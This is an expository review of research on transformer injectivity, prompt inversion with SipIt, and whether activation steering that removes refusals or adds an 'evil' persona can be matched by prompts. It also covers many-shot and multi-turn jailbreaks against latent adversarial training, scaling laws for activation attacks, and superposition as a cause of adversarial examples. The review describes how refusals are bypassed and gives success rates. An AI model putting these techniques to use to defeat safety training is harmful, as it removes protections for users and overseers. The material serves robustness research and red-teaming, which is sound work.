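A map is injective if different inputs always give different outputs. Several parts of a transformer are not injective. Normalisation, for instance, gives some different vectors the same output. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) nevertheless proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that a complete decoder-only transformer, in which each token draws only on itself and earlier tokens, almost surely gives every prompt a different last-token state. "Almost surely" means that some weights do give two prompts the same state, but training from random initial weights has zero probability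 of reaching them.

The proof takes two prompts, s and s′, and treats the squared distance between their states as a function of the weights θ:

D(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

Here r(s; θ) is the last-token state of s. The network consists of operations such as sums, products and exponentials. These are real-analytic, meaning that near any point they equal a convergent power series, so D is real-analytic too. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, i.e. one with no volume.

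Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first possibility by constructing one choice of weights for which D is above zero. If the prompts end in different tokens, their construction gives those tokens different embeddings and switches off the rest of the network. If the prompts end in the same token, it sets an attention head to carry information from the first position where they differ to the last position.

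A model with a single weight w shows why one example is enough. Suppose the first prompt produces the state w and the second produces w². At w = 2 the states are 2 and 4, so they are not always equal. They are equal only when w is 0 or 1, and a random w is almost surely neither.

The probability of a collision stays at zero after any fixed number of gradient descent steps, because each step is also a real-analytic map. Nikolaou and colleagues show that a step can stretch or bend the space of weights but cannot squeeze a region with volume into a set without any. Someone can still build a collision deliberately, for example by giving two tokens the same embedding.

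The researchers also searched for collisions in trained models. They compared the last-token states of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no collisions, which they defined as distances below 10⁻⁶. The closest pair in the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B was 0.001 apart. In GPT-2 Small and Gemma3-1B, they then took the ten prompts with the closest states and appended each token in the vocabulary in turn. This gave more than 343 billion pairs per model, and none collided.

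### Recovering a prompt from its states

If every prompt has its own states, the states identify the prompt. Nikolaou and colleagues built an algorithm called SipIt that recovers it. SipIt needs the states at every token position in one layer. Because each state depends only on the tokens up to that position, the algorithm can work from left to right:

1. Start with the tokens recovered so far, which at first means none.
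2. Add a candidate token, run the model, and compute the state at the new position.
3. If this state matches the observed one, keep the token and move to the next position.
4. If it does not, try another candidate, using gradients to choose a promising one.

For a prompt of T tokens and a vocabulary of V tokens, this takes at most T × V attempts. With 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 32,000, that is 640,000 attempts, compared with about 10⁹⁰ for searching every possible prompt. SipIt recovered 100 test prompts of 20 tokens each from GPT-2 Small without error, in an average of 28 seconds per prompt. Trying the candidates in random order took more than an hour per prompt.

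The algorithm still finds the right token when the observed state is noisy, as long as the error is less than half the distance between the two closest candidate states.

Critics of latent attacks can also use SipIt to test steered states. If another prompt of the same length produces exactly those states, the algorithm will find it.

### Steering vectors computed from the model

Mishra and colleagues apply the same reasoning to difference-of-means vectors. Let v(θ) be the average state over one set of prompts minus the average over another. If the attacker steers the prompt s, some other prompt s′ matches the result only when this function is zero:

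g(θ) = ‖r(s′; θ) − (r(s; θ) + v(θ))‖²

Sums and averages of real-analytic functions are real-analytic, so g is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero. Mishra and colleagues construct weights that make g positive for each way the two prompts can differ: in length, in their last token, or in an earlier token. Each s′ can therefore match only for a set of weights with measure zero. There are countably many prompts s′, and a countable union of sets of measure zero also has measure zero, so with probability one no prompt matches.

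The proof places two conditions on the sets of prompts used to compute the vector. The prompts must not all have the same length, and the prompts in a set must not all share the same token at any position. Taken literally, the second condition fails for chat models, because their templates begin every prompt with the same tokens. The theorem probably still holds. For example, when s and s′ have different last tokens, the construction fails only if every prompt in the first set ends with the last token of s′ and every prompt in the second ends with the last token of s. Ordinary sets of prompts don't fit that pattern.

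An attacker could also pick another prompt and compute v = h′ − h, so that the steered state exactly equals that prompt's state. The theorem for adversarial vectors assumes this match at one position and shows that the same vector almost surely does not give one at the next. This matters because steering adds the same vector at every position.

This last theorem does not cover every latent attack. The adversaries that Sheshadri and colleagues train against can use a different vector at each prompt token, so they could copy the states of another prompt of the same length at every position. But projected gradient descent only raises or lowers a loss, and nothing in that procedure makes it stop exactly at one of those points.

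### Searching for a matching prompt

Mishra and colleagues tested their claim on three chat models with about 0.5 to 1 billion parameters: Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen-2.5-0.5B and Gemma-3-1B. They steered the models in two ways, using ten prompts for each. One method removed the refusal direction, and the other added an "evil" persona vector, a direction associated with a malicious character. When asked how to get ahead quickly in a career, Llama normally recommended clear goals and a strong network, but under persona steering it recommended sabotaging rivals.

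SipIt recovered the original prompts from unsteered states in all three models. Given steered states, it failed at the first token for every model and prompt. This agrees with the theorem, but the test is strict. A jailbreak only has to change the reply, so it doesn't need to match the steered state at the first token.

The researchers next made the algorithm accept the closest token at each position, even if it did not match. This usually recovered the original prompt, and otherwise produced something close to it. The model then answered these prompts as it does without steering. Stronger steering did not bring the states nearer to other tokens.

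Some geometry helps explain this. Let u = h′ − h be the gap between the original token's state and another candidate's. The steered state h + v is closer to the other candidate only if

2 v · u > ‖u‖²

This means v must point towards the candidate and carry the state past the halfway mark. If no token lies in the direction of v, the original token stays the nearest however long v is. The result therefore suggests that swapping a word and steering move the state in quite different directions.

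SipIt covers only prompts of the same length, so Mishra and colleagues also tried longer ones. Before the test request, they placed up to 64 examples of harmful requests, each with a compliant answer from the steered model. This is a known way of getting past refusals. With 32 or 64 examples, Llama often stopped refusing.

As the researchers added more examples, the attack became more successful, but Llama's states moved further from the steered ones. If the examples worked as steering does, the states should have moved closer. The distance also grew in Qwen and Gemma, but only slightly.

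Mishra and colleagues conclude that the two attacks get past refusal by different mechanisms. The distances are weak evidence for this, because they include every difference between two states. Sixty-four examples change many things unrelated to refusal, and the part of the change that affects refusal could still be the same as under steering. Measuring the states along the refusal direction alone would have tested the conclusion more directly.

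In another experiment, which isolates the difference better, they put a steered reply into the prompt of Llama-3.2-1B and told the model to copy it. The model copied it word for word, but its latent states at those words still differed from the steered ones, so identical text can come from different latent states. Neither an automatic prompt optimiser nor a search over prefixes of up to 15 continuous vectors reproduced steered replies.

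Other studies have also found differences between steering and prompting. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) computed a model's states for the same reply with and without an instruction in the prompt. The instruction changed the states strongly at some tokens and barely at others, whereas common steering methods add the same vector everywhere. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) reports that, in simple tasks such as adding days to a weekday, steering in a straight line takes a model far from the curved surface where its ordinary states lie. Steering along that surface gave more natural outputs, so an attacker who did this might stay closer to states that inputs produce.

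### Steering against a text attack

The theorem is about latent states, but developers care about how a model behaves. Mishra and colleagues therefore compared refusal steering with a simple text-only attack. They ran both on 572 harmful requests and counted an attack as successful if the reply contained no phrase from a list of common refusals.

| Model | Success with no attack | Success of text attack | Success of steering |
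|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 0.559 | 0.997 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-3-270M | 0.498 | 0.993 | 0.990 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.477 | 0.774 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.161 | 0.960 | 0.980 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.397 | 0.981 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.038 | 0.928 | 0.990 |
| Llama-3-8B with latent adversarial training | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.910 |

The phrase list is a loose measure. By this count, Qwen failed on more than half of the requests with no attack. A reply that opens with a strong warning and then gives little help would also count as a successful attack.

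Both attacks usually succeeded on the first six models, so a tester who tried only steering would have correctly expected prompts to cause failures too. The last row is the main evidence for treating the two attacks separately. Latent adversarial training cut the text attack's success rate from 0.928 to 0.000 but steering's only from 0.990 to 0.910, so a tester who tried only steering would have missed nearly all of the improvement.

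Sheshadri and colleagues also found their trained Llama-3-8B hard to jailbreak with text. None of the six attacks they tried succeeded more than 7 percent of the time. But in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024), experienced testers held longer conversations with a Llama-3-8B defended by latent adversarial training and obtained more than 70 percent of the harmful behaviours they sought.

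The zero in the table therefore shows that one text attack failed, and a developer could not conclude from it that the model was safe. Steering correctly indicated that the model could still produce harmful replies, but not which prompts would produce them. The experiments also don't show that the testers and the steering vector exploited the same weakness.

Mishra and colleagues recommend that developers report the two success rates separately. A high score under steering matters directly for an open-weight model, but for a model behind a chat interface they would treat it as a sign of internal sensitivity until someone finds a prompt that works. They add that some jailbreaks may succeed without resembling steering.

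### Limits of the result

The experiments on matching prompts used small models because checking every token takes a lot of compute. These models also answer without first writing out a chain of reasoning. Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that no experiment could rule out a matching prompt, since there are too many prompts to try. Their case for unreachability therefore depends on the proof.

The proof assumes that activations are real numbers with unlimited precision. Computers round them, and quantisation rounds them further to save memory. Llama-3.2-1B has 2,048 numbers in each latent state. If each number takes 16 bits, there are 2³²⁷⁶⁸ possible states. The model's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so there are roughly 2³³⁹⁰⁰ possible prompts of 2,000 tokens. There are more prompts than states, so some prompts must share a last-token state.

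*Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (2024) had already shown that certain long prompts can produce last-token states too close together for low-precision arithmetic to separate. Such collisions still seem rare in practice. Nikolaou and colleagues found none after reducing the weights of several models to 4 bits. In *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025), Von Strauss rounded the activations instead and found none at 8 bits and a few at 4 bits. As Von Strauss also points out, the proof that training preserves injectivity does not cover training with low-precision updates.

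Mishra and colleagues also exclude quantisation from their theorem, but their experiments gave similar results on a 4-bit version of Llama-3.2-1B. Even if rounding caused a few ordinary prompts to produce the same state, that would not mean a prompt could produce a steered state, so rounding leaves a gap in the proof but gives little reason to doubt its conclusion.

The restriction to exact equality matters more. Adding a random amount of about a billionth to one activation would almost surely create an unreachable state too, but it would hardly ever change the reply. Even the researchers' own baseline needed some tolerance, because running prompts in batches slightly alters the states. They accepted a token as a match if its state was much closer than the next best candidate's.

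A prompt might still come close to a steered state, and the theorem does not exclude a prompt that has the same effect from a different state. *One Token Can Be Enough* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) gives conditions under which steering exactly matches a prompt's effect on one attention head, though not on a whole model. In *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, Akar (2026) searched for text that would imitate a steering vector. The resulting text reproduced the effect of an "answer in German" vector almost perfectly, but only partly reproduced the effect of a vector against refusal.

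## The case that hidden states are weak because attackers control so many dimensions

Choosing one token of a prompt from a vocabulary of perhaps 50,000 gives an attacker about 16 bits of control. Editing the vector behind that token lets them set hundreds or thousands of numbers, which gives them 8,192 bits even in a small language model. Fort (2025) argues in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations and Tokens* that this difference explains most of the strength of latent attacks. On this account, an attack succeeds when the attacker controls enough bits of input for each bit of output they want to dictate.

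The idea comes from image classifiers. A network for the ImageNet photo collection typically takes in 150,528 numbers, or more than a million bits, and chooses among 1,000 classes, which takes only ten bits to specify. Fort hypothesizes that this mismatch is a key reason why adversarial examples exist. The hypothesis is hard to test on images because the number of classes is small and fixed. A language model can be treated as a classifier whose classes are all the possible continuations of a text, so a researcher can enlarge the output by asking for a longer continuation.

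### Counting bits

Let d be the width of each token's vector (not the perturbation, as in earlier formulas), p the number of bits in each of its numbers, and V the size of the vocabulary. An attacker who can change the vectors of a tokens controls a·d·p bits. A continuation of t tokens takes t·log₂V bits to specify. If every bit of output costs c bits of input, the longest continuation the attacker can dictate satisfies

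a · d · p = c · t_max · log₂V

which gives

t_max = k · a, where k = d · p / (c · log₂V)

Fort calls c the attack resistance and k the attack multiplier. With d = 512 dimensions, p = 16 bits per dimension, a vocabulary of V = 50,000 tokens and c = 20, one vector carries 512 × 16 = 8,192 bits. Each output token takes 15.6 bits to specify, so controlling it requires 20 × 15.6 = 312 bits of input. By attacking one token, an attacker can therefore control 8,192 / 312, or about 26, output tokens.

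Counting gives only an upper limit on the length of text an attacker can force at will. There are 2⁸¹⁹² possible vectors, and each leads to one continuation if the model always picks its most likely next token. At any length above 8,192 / 15.6, or about 525, tokens, there are therefore some texts that no attacker could force. This limit corresponds to c = 1. Only experiments can show whether models reach a roughly fixed fraction of it.

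The formula also covers weaker attacks. If the attacker controls only a fraction f of the numbers in each vector, or needs one perturbation to force a different continuation for each of n contexts, then t_max = k·f·a / n.

### Dictating random text

Fort tested eight models with 33 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Each run started with a context and a target continuation, both made of random tokens. An optimiser then took 300 gradient steps to find changes to the first *a* vectors that made the target likely. Using random targets keeps the measurement from depending on which continuations the model already rates as likely, but it leaves open whether such control exposes an existing failure or creates a new one.

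One illustration used the ordinary text prompt "A simple math problem: 1 + 2 =". Changing 25 of the 1,024 numbers in the vector for "A" made the model answer "turtle". Changing all 1,024 made it output a 40-token poem about soldiers and death. Pythia-410M, the only model in the comparison with vectors of that width, has a k of about 70, so a 40-token poem was well within what the attacker could force.

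In most models, t_max grew almost linearly with a. In Pythia-1.4B, attacking one token gave a t_max of 124, two gave 262, four gave 511 and eight gave 910. A single perturbation that had to work in eight contexts at once controlled about 17 tokens in each, or 134 in total. The attack also worked when the target was far from the attacked token. In Pythia-70M, separating them by up to 100 random tokens made no visible difference, and at 2,000 tokens k was still about 8.

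| Model | Width d | Multiplier k | Resistance c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 512 | 24.2 | 21.7 |
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 36.2 | 21.7 |
| Pythia-410M | 1,024 | 70.1 | 15.0 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 128.4 | 16.3 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 2,560 | 104.9 | 25.0 |
| Phi-1 (1.3B) | 2,048 | 42.8 | 49.0 |
| Phi-1.5 (1.3B) | 2,048 | 78.4 | 26.8 |
| TinyStories-33M | 768 | 27.2 | 28.9 |

Fort describes the resistance as remarkably stable, between about 16 and 25, which is a fair description of the Pythia models but not of the other three. Because the resistance c is calculated from the multiplier k, the formula fits each model by construction, so the test is whether c stays the same across models. It varies by a factor of about three, which is modest for models whose sizes differ by a factor of 85. But three of the models have the same width and almost the same vocabulary, so equal resistance would give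 them nearly equal multipliers, and theirs are 43, 78 and 128. Pythia-2.8B is wider than Pythia-1.4B and would have a multiplier of about 160 if their resistance were equal, but its multiplier is lower than the smaller model's.

The scoring was also generous. Fort defined t_max as the target length at which the model predicts half of the tokens correctly, so a t_max of 26 means about 13 correct tokens. The model also received the correct earlier tokens before each prediction, so a mistake did not carry over into later ones.

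*Progressive Cramming* (Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues, 2026) shows how much that can matter. The researchers optimised a single vector, placed before the text, to make Llama-3.1-8B reproduce passages from books. Given the correct earlier tokens, the model predicted 99.1 percent of tokens correctly. When it had to continue from its own output, only 0.4 percent matched, because the few errors fell on the first two tokens. The researchers then lengthened the target one token at a time and required a perfect match at each stage. With that method, one vector made the model reproduce an average of 1,438 tokens without a mistake. t_max does not measure this capacity for long, exact reproduction.

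### Tokens against activations

If an attack's strength depends on how many bits the attacker controls, replacing tokens should be weaker than editing vectors, but only in proportion to the bits. Fort tested this on Pythia-70M with contexts of 40 random tokens. The attack went through the first positions one by one, tried every token in the vocabulary at each, and kept the best. Forcing one chosen output token took about 12 replacements, forcing two took 17, and forcing four took 33. On average, the attacker had to replace about eight input tokens for each output token.

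Editing one activation vector in the same model dictates about 24 output tokens, roughly 200 times as many as replacing one input token does. But a vector has about 525 times as many bits as a token, so replacing tokens is the more efficient attack per bit. It takes about 8 bits of input to control each bit of output, compared with about 22 for activations. Fort finds this natural because training exposes a model to tokens and not to arbitrary vectors.

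The best evidence for counting bits is that two such different attacks have resistances that differ by only a factor of 2.6. However, this result comes from one small model and targets of at most four tokens. A search that fixes one position at a time can also miss better combinations. The comparison assumes that all 16 bits of each number matter, which Fort doubts. If only 6 of them did, the resistance to activation attacks would be about 8, the same as for tokens, and if only 3 did, activation attacks would be more efficient than token attacks. None of the experiments varied the precision.

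If the same rate also held for long prompts, an attacker who freely chose 1,000 tokens could dictate about 120 random output tokens. Prompt attackers could then still control the output, using longer prompts to make up for having fewer bits at each position. The difficulty would be finding the right prompt, since tokens are discrete.

### Unlimited size, first layer only

Fort put no limit on the size of the perturbation. In the "turtle" example, one of the numbers changed by more than 8. The experiments therefore measure how much one freely chosen vector can control, rather than how close an ordinary latent state lies to a harmful one. The size limit ε in latent adversarial training concerns that closeness.

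All the detailed experiments changed vectors just after the embedding layer. The argument for latent attacks as safety tests relies on deeper layers, where a model is supposed to hold compressed, abstract concepts, so these results neither support nor weaken it. Fort mentions some exploratory experiments on later layers, but the multipliers in the table all come from the first layer.

After the last attention step, no information passes between tokens, so changing the first token's state can alter only the prediction at that position. One attacked token then controls at most one output token, instead of 26 or 128. The formula does not reflect this drop, because it gives the same k at every layer as long as the residual stream keeps the same width, which it does throughout the model. The experiments do not show where the multiplier falls.

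### Whether width sets the limit

Research on text compression provides what amounts to an independent test. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) placed one trainable vector before a text and optimised it until the model could reproduce the text from that vector. Their theoretical ceiling is the same as Fort's with c = 1. When the text was random words, one vector held 72 tokens in Pythia-410M and 139 in Pythia-1.4B, close to the multipliers of 70 and 128 in the table above.

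The agreement is partly luck. Kuratov and colleagues required 99 percent of tokens to be correct rather than half, but they allowed up to 5,000 optimisation steps instead of 300. A longer search evidently achieves more with the same vector, so the resistance depends on the attacker's effort as well as the model.

They also confirmed that capacity grows almost linearly with the number of vectors. Pythia-160M reproduced 2,016 tokens from 32 vectors, nearly filling its context window. Vector width predicted capacity much less well. Among six models with vectors of 2,048 numbers, the longest random text that fitted into one vector ranged from 116 tokens in OPT-1.3B to 382 in Sheared-LLaMA-1.3B. For these two models, the formula gives resistances of about 18 and 6. The newer models generally held more, which the researchers attribute to better pre-training.

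Mezentsev and Oseledets (2025), in *Exploring the Latent Capacity of LLMs for One-Step Text Generation*, found an even weaker link between a model's width and how much text it could be made to produce. They used two trained vectors to make a model produce a whole text in a single pass. Three Pythia models, with widths from 768 to 2,048, each produced about 90 tokens of random words. Llama-3.2-1B, which is no wider than the largest of them, produced 256.

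Depth also matters, although the formula doesn't include it. Tarasov and colleagues cut models down to their first few layers, repaired them with brief fine-tuning, and measured how much text they could reproduce exactly from one vector. At the same width, Llama-3.1-8B reproduced 97 tokens with only its first layer, 184 with two layers, 400 with four, and 1,438 with all 32. They interpret this to mean that width stores the text and depth unpacks it. If so, a vector inserted at a late layer should produce less text, because fewer layers remain to unpack it.

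Making a model reproduce a text is also different from representing the text's meaning. When Tarasov and colleagues placed a trained vector before the passage it encoded, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings, fell from 62 to 41 percent. They call this effect brittle steering and trace it to the early layers. Blocking the vector's influence in those layers restored normal accuracy, but the model could no longer reproduce the text from the vector.

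The number of bits an attacker must control per token also depends on the text. Kuratov and colleagues could fit 1,568 tokens of ordinary prose into one Llama-3.1-8B vector, but only 792 tokens of random words. The vector reduced the model's uncertainty by a similar amount in both cases. Fort's figure of about 16 bits per token is therefore right for random text but too high for text to which the model already assigns a high probability. An attacker who wants a fluent harmful reply may need much less control than the formula implies. The refusal direction is a more extreme case, since one vector changes the replies to many different requests. Counting the bits for each reply separately makes sense only if the model has no shared mechanism behind the replies.

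### Dimension in image classifiers

The language experiments did not test the dimension account with small perturbations, but later work on images has. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) compares classifiers on the same kinds of images at different resolutions and concludes that attacks become consistently easier as resolution rises. On one dataset, going from 64 to 400 pixels a side cut the average squared change needed per pixel by a factor of about 15, but the number of pixels grew 39-fold, so the total squared change rose by a factor of about 2.5. Higher resolution therefore made the attacks harder to see without making them smaller in straight-line distance, the measure most latent attacks use.

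Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, study a different dimension, that of the set of all images a network assigns to a given class with more than 90 percent confidence. In a standard classifier of small colour photographs, the set for "cat" varies in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible directions, and most of its members look like noise. Real photographs of one class vary in only about 10 to 20 directions.

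A set that extends in nearly every direction comes close to every image. In a simplified model where the set is a d-dimensional ellipsoid in a D-dimensional space, each of the D − d missing directions adds about 1/6 to the expected squared distance from a random image. With D = 3,072, the expected squared distance is about 500 for a set with few dimensions and about 50 for a set with all 3,072.

The researchers then compared 18 networks. When attacks could change each pixel value by at most 8 steps out of 255, accuracy ranged from 0 to 71 percent. The more robust networks had lower-dimensional sets, down to about 250 dimensions. This pattern fits the geometric explanation, but it does not show that having fewer dimensions makes a network robust. Robustness may instead reduce the number of dimensions, because a network that resists attacks has to keep each class's set away from images of other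 classes.

All 18 networks take in 3,072 numbers and choose among ten classes, so the mismatch between input and output size is the same in each. Yet some fail on every attacked image and others on fewer than a third. The size of the space an attacker controls cannot explain that difference. Fort had left room for such a difference, suggesting that adversarial training probably changes the resistance. Salvatore and colleagues leave language models to future work.

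## The case that compressed representations are themselves a source of weakness

Networks with the same numbers of inputs and outputs can differ so much in robustness that what they learn in training must matter too. One proposal is that compressed representations make a network easy to attack. Casper and colleagues also argue from compression, but they expect it to help testers by giving them less to search. "Compressed" has four meanings in this debate, and the two arguments rely on different ones.

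### What "compressed" can mean

The simplest meaning of "compressed" is that a latent state contains fewer numbers than the input. This is true of many image classifiers, such as ResNet-18, which reduces 150,528 numbers to 512. But in transformers, the vector for a token has far more bits than the token itself, so this kind of compression cannot explain why their latent states are easier to search.

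Compression can also mean losing information. *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction* (2026) reports that compressing images before they reach a classifier makes attacks of the same size more damaging, because it shrinks the region around each image that the classifier labels correctly. But that result is about image files, not what a network learns. Transformers don't seem to lose much information, since Nikolaou and colleagues could recover whole prompts from latent states, though later layers may ignore much of that information.

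For Casper and colleagues' argument to work, "compressed" must instead mean that a model represents its concepts along a small number of directions, so a tester has only those directions to search.

Compressibility can also help an attacker. In *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues (2025) studied networks that a developer could shrink with little loss because a few neurons or directions account for most of the weights' overall size. A weight matrix usually stretches some directions more than others. Suppose one stretches 400 perpendicular directions by a factor of 1 each. Its overall size, the square root of the sum of the squared factors, is 20. If training keeps that size but concentrates all of it in one direction, the matrix stretches that direction by a factor of 20, so a small input change along it causes a large latent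 change.

Pushing networks towards this structure while holding the overall size fixed lowered their accuracy under attack. In a small network for handwritten digits, the attacks also lined up with the most stretched directions. Adversarial training made networks more robust overall but did not remove the effect. Concentrating the weights also made networks vulnerable to universal perturbations, whereas simply enlarging them did not.

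A latent search should find such directions quickly, because the loss can rise fastest along them. But they may be unrelated to the failure the tester is looking for, such as a trojan.

Most recent work uses a fourth meaning, superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. Superposition makes the search space less likely to be small, because there are more features to test than dimensions, and pushing on one feature disturbs others.

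Superposition doesn't let a layer hold more bits. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, that rearranging features doesn't change the number of distinguishable states. A layer can represent more features than it has dimensions because only a few are active at once. Specifying which k of n features are active takes on the order of k log₂(n/k) bits, so 100 active features out of a million need about 1,300 bits. A latent state of 4,096 16-bit numbers has 65,536 bits, so a layer can run short of dimensions while it still has plenty of bits.

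### Superposition and interference

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "is in French" or "mentions a dog". Suppose each feature i has its own direction vᵢ in the latent space. The latent state is then the sum of these directions, each multiplied by the feature's activation aᵢ:

h = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ

To read feature j, a later layer takes the dot product of h with vⱼ. If every direction has length 1, the result is

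vⱼ · h = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vⱼ · vᵢ), summed over every other feature i

The first term is the feature's own activation, and the sum is interference from the other features, weighted by how much their directions overlap with vⱼ. Features with orthogonal directions do not interfere with each other, but a space with m dimensions has at most m mutually orthogonal directions, so if a layer represents more than m features, some of their directions must overlap.

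The definition in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) also requires that some decoder can approximately recover the features. This is possible when features are sparse, meaning most are zero on any given input. The interference that remains is often small enough for a threshold to remove.

An attacker can make small amounts of interference add up. Suppose 100 features each overlap with a target feature by 0.05. Raising one of them by 0.1 adds 0.005 to the target's reading, but raising all 100 by 0.1 adds 0.5.

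Superposition seems to be common. Llama 3 8B has 4,096 numbers in its residual stream but scores more than 128,000 possible next tokens, so the directions it uses for scoring cannot all be orthogonal. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) reports that language models show strong superposition and agree quantitatively with the paper's toy model. Some of the overlap may be useful. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an older argument that when related concepts share directions, what a network learns about one carries over to the others.

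### Five features in two dimensions

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained a small network to compress five features into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were usually active, the network represented the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was zero 80 percent of the time, the network kept four, arranged as two pairs of opposites. At 90 percent, it kept all five and arranged them as a pentagon, with 72 degrees between neighbours.

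A simplified pentagon shows how an attacker can use the overlaps. Suppose a classifier has five inputs, one for each feature, and picks the feature with the highest reading. When feature 1's input is 1 and the others are 0, the latent state points along feature 1, whose reading is 1. Feature 2 still has a reading of cos 72°, or 0.31, even though its input is 0.

An attacker wants the classifier to answer 2. Stevinson and colleagues prove which input change d does this most efficiently in a linear network:

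d ∝ Eᵀ(w₂ − w₁)

E is the matrix that turns inputs into latent states, w₁ and w₂ are the directions along which the classifier reads features 1 and 2, and ∝ means "is proportional to". Changing the input by d raises the second reading relative to the first by the dot product of d with Eᵀ(w₂ − w₁). For a d of fixed length, this dot product is largest when d points in the same direction as Eᵀ(w₂ − w₁).

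In the pentagon, the network writes and reads each feature along the same direction, so each input changes in proportion to how much its direction overlaps with w₂ − w₁. The smallest change that makes readings 1 and 2 equal is:

| Feature | Direction | Reading before | Change to input | Reading after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0° | 1.00 | −0.14 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 72° | 0.31 | +0.14 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 144° | −0.81 | +0.22 | −0.25 |
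| 4 | 216° | −0.81 | 0 | −0.81 |
| 5 | 288° | 0.31 | −0.22 | −0.25 |

The change has length 0.37, and a slightly larger one makes the classifier answer 2. That answer is wrong, because feature 1 is still by far the largest, at 0.86 against 0.14 for feature 2. The attacker changes features 3 and 5 the most, although neither is the right answer or the target. If features cannot go below zero, feature 5 has to stay where it is and the attacker needs a change of length 0.47.

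With five dimensions, the network could make all five directions orthogonal. The attacker would then have to lower input 1 by 0.5 and raise input 2 by 0.5, a change of length 0.71, and would gain nothing by changing the other inputs. Any larger change in that direction makes input 2 the largest, so the classifier would be right to answer 2, and removing the overlap would therefore remove the attack.

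### Evidence from toy models and ResNet-18

Elhage and colleagues found the same effect in trained toy models. As superposition formed, vulnerability to attack more than tripled and closely tracked the number of features per dimension. Adversarial training also reduced superposition, but removing it completely required attacks 80 percent as large as the input. They hesitated to say how far this explained adversarial examples in practice, because good explanations not involving superposition already existed.

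*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) argues that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples, partly because it could explain several known facts together. On this account, adversarial changes look like noise because they combine many unrelated features, attacks carry over between networks that arrange their features similarly, and robust networks lose accuracy on ordinary inputs because they have to represent fewer features.

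They also trained 30 toy models, each with 100 features in 20 dimensions, and varied how often the features were active. Models with more superposition were generally easier to attack. The clear exception was that vulnerability dropped when the features formed pairs of opposites, so the arrangement of features matters as well as their number.

The researchers then reversed the experiment by training toy models against attacks. These models represented fewer features per dimension than ordinary ones. In one example the researchers examined closely, interference between features was about twice as high in the ordinary model as in the one trained against attacks.

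Gorton and Lewis's last piece of evidence comes from ResNet-18. Nobody can count a real network's features directly, so they used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that learn to rebuild a latent state from a few directions in a large dictionary. With the same number of active directions, the autoencoders rebuilt the states of more robust ResNets more accurately. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition and say they can think of no other explanation.

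Another possible explanation is that the states vary in fewer dimensions, which would also make them easier to reconstruct, however much their features overlap. Shi and colleagues object that the researchers did not test for such confounds, and describe work by Bereska and colleagues, who used a different autoencoder measure and found that the number of features can rise as a network becomes more robust.

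Gorton and Lewis also found that adversarial images activated more features than ordinary ones. In the last stage of ResNet-18, the average rose from 126 to 351 under projected gradient descent, but it barely rose under the single-step fast gradient sign attack. The increase fits the idea that attackers combine many features, but it may partly reflect the autoencoder, which may need more directions to represent states unlike those in its training data.

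Only the toy experiments changed superposition and measured the effect on robustness. Gorton and Lewis had no way to do this in a real network.

### Predicting attacks from overlaps

Stevinson and colleagues tested a more precise claim, that the overlaps determine which changes an attacker will find. In their synthetic task, several inputs give evidence for each class, and the right answer is the class with the largest total, so they could recompute the right answer after every attack. They trained linear networks to solve the task through a narrow layer and attacked them with projected gradient descent.

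The attacks closely matched the formula. The cosine similarity between the two (1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones) was 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in ten dimensions, and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. For random changes, it was about zero. When the layer had as many dimensions as classes, the network learned perpendicular class directions, and none of 1,000 attempts produced an adversarial example.

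In another test, the researchers forced one class to stay orthogonal to the rest. Attacks between the other classes then did not change that class's inputs. This is good evidence for the mechanism, because the test removes one class's overlaps while the other classes stay in superposition.

The formula also explains when an attack on one network works on another. It depends only on dot products between directions, and rotating all the directions together leaves these unchanged. Two networks with the same arrangement therefore have the same best attack, even if one arrangement is a rotated copy of the other. The researchers varied how strongly the inputs were correlated during training:

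- With uncorrelated inputs, separately trained networks arranged their classes differently, and only 5 percent of attacks transferred.
- When classes tended to be active in pairs, 33 percent transferred.
- When correlations linked all the classes in a ring, the networks learned nearly the same arrangement, and 98 percent transferred.

The amount of compression alone cannot predict an attack. In one of the researchers' examples, two networks each store three classes in two dimensions, with classes 1 and 2 at right angles. In one network, class 3 lies halfway between them, so it overlaps equally with both and plays no part in an attack from class 1 to class 2. In the other, class 3 overlaps positively with class 1 and negatively with class 2, so the attacker gains a lot by lowering class 3.

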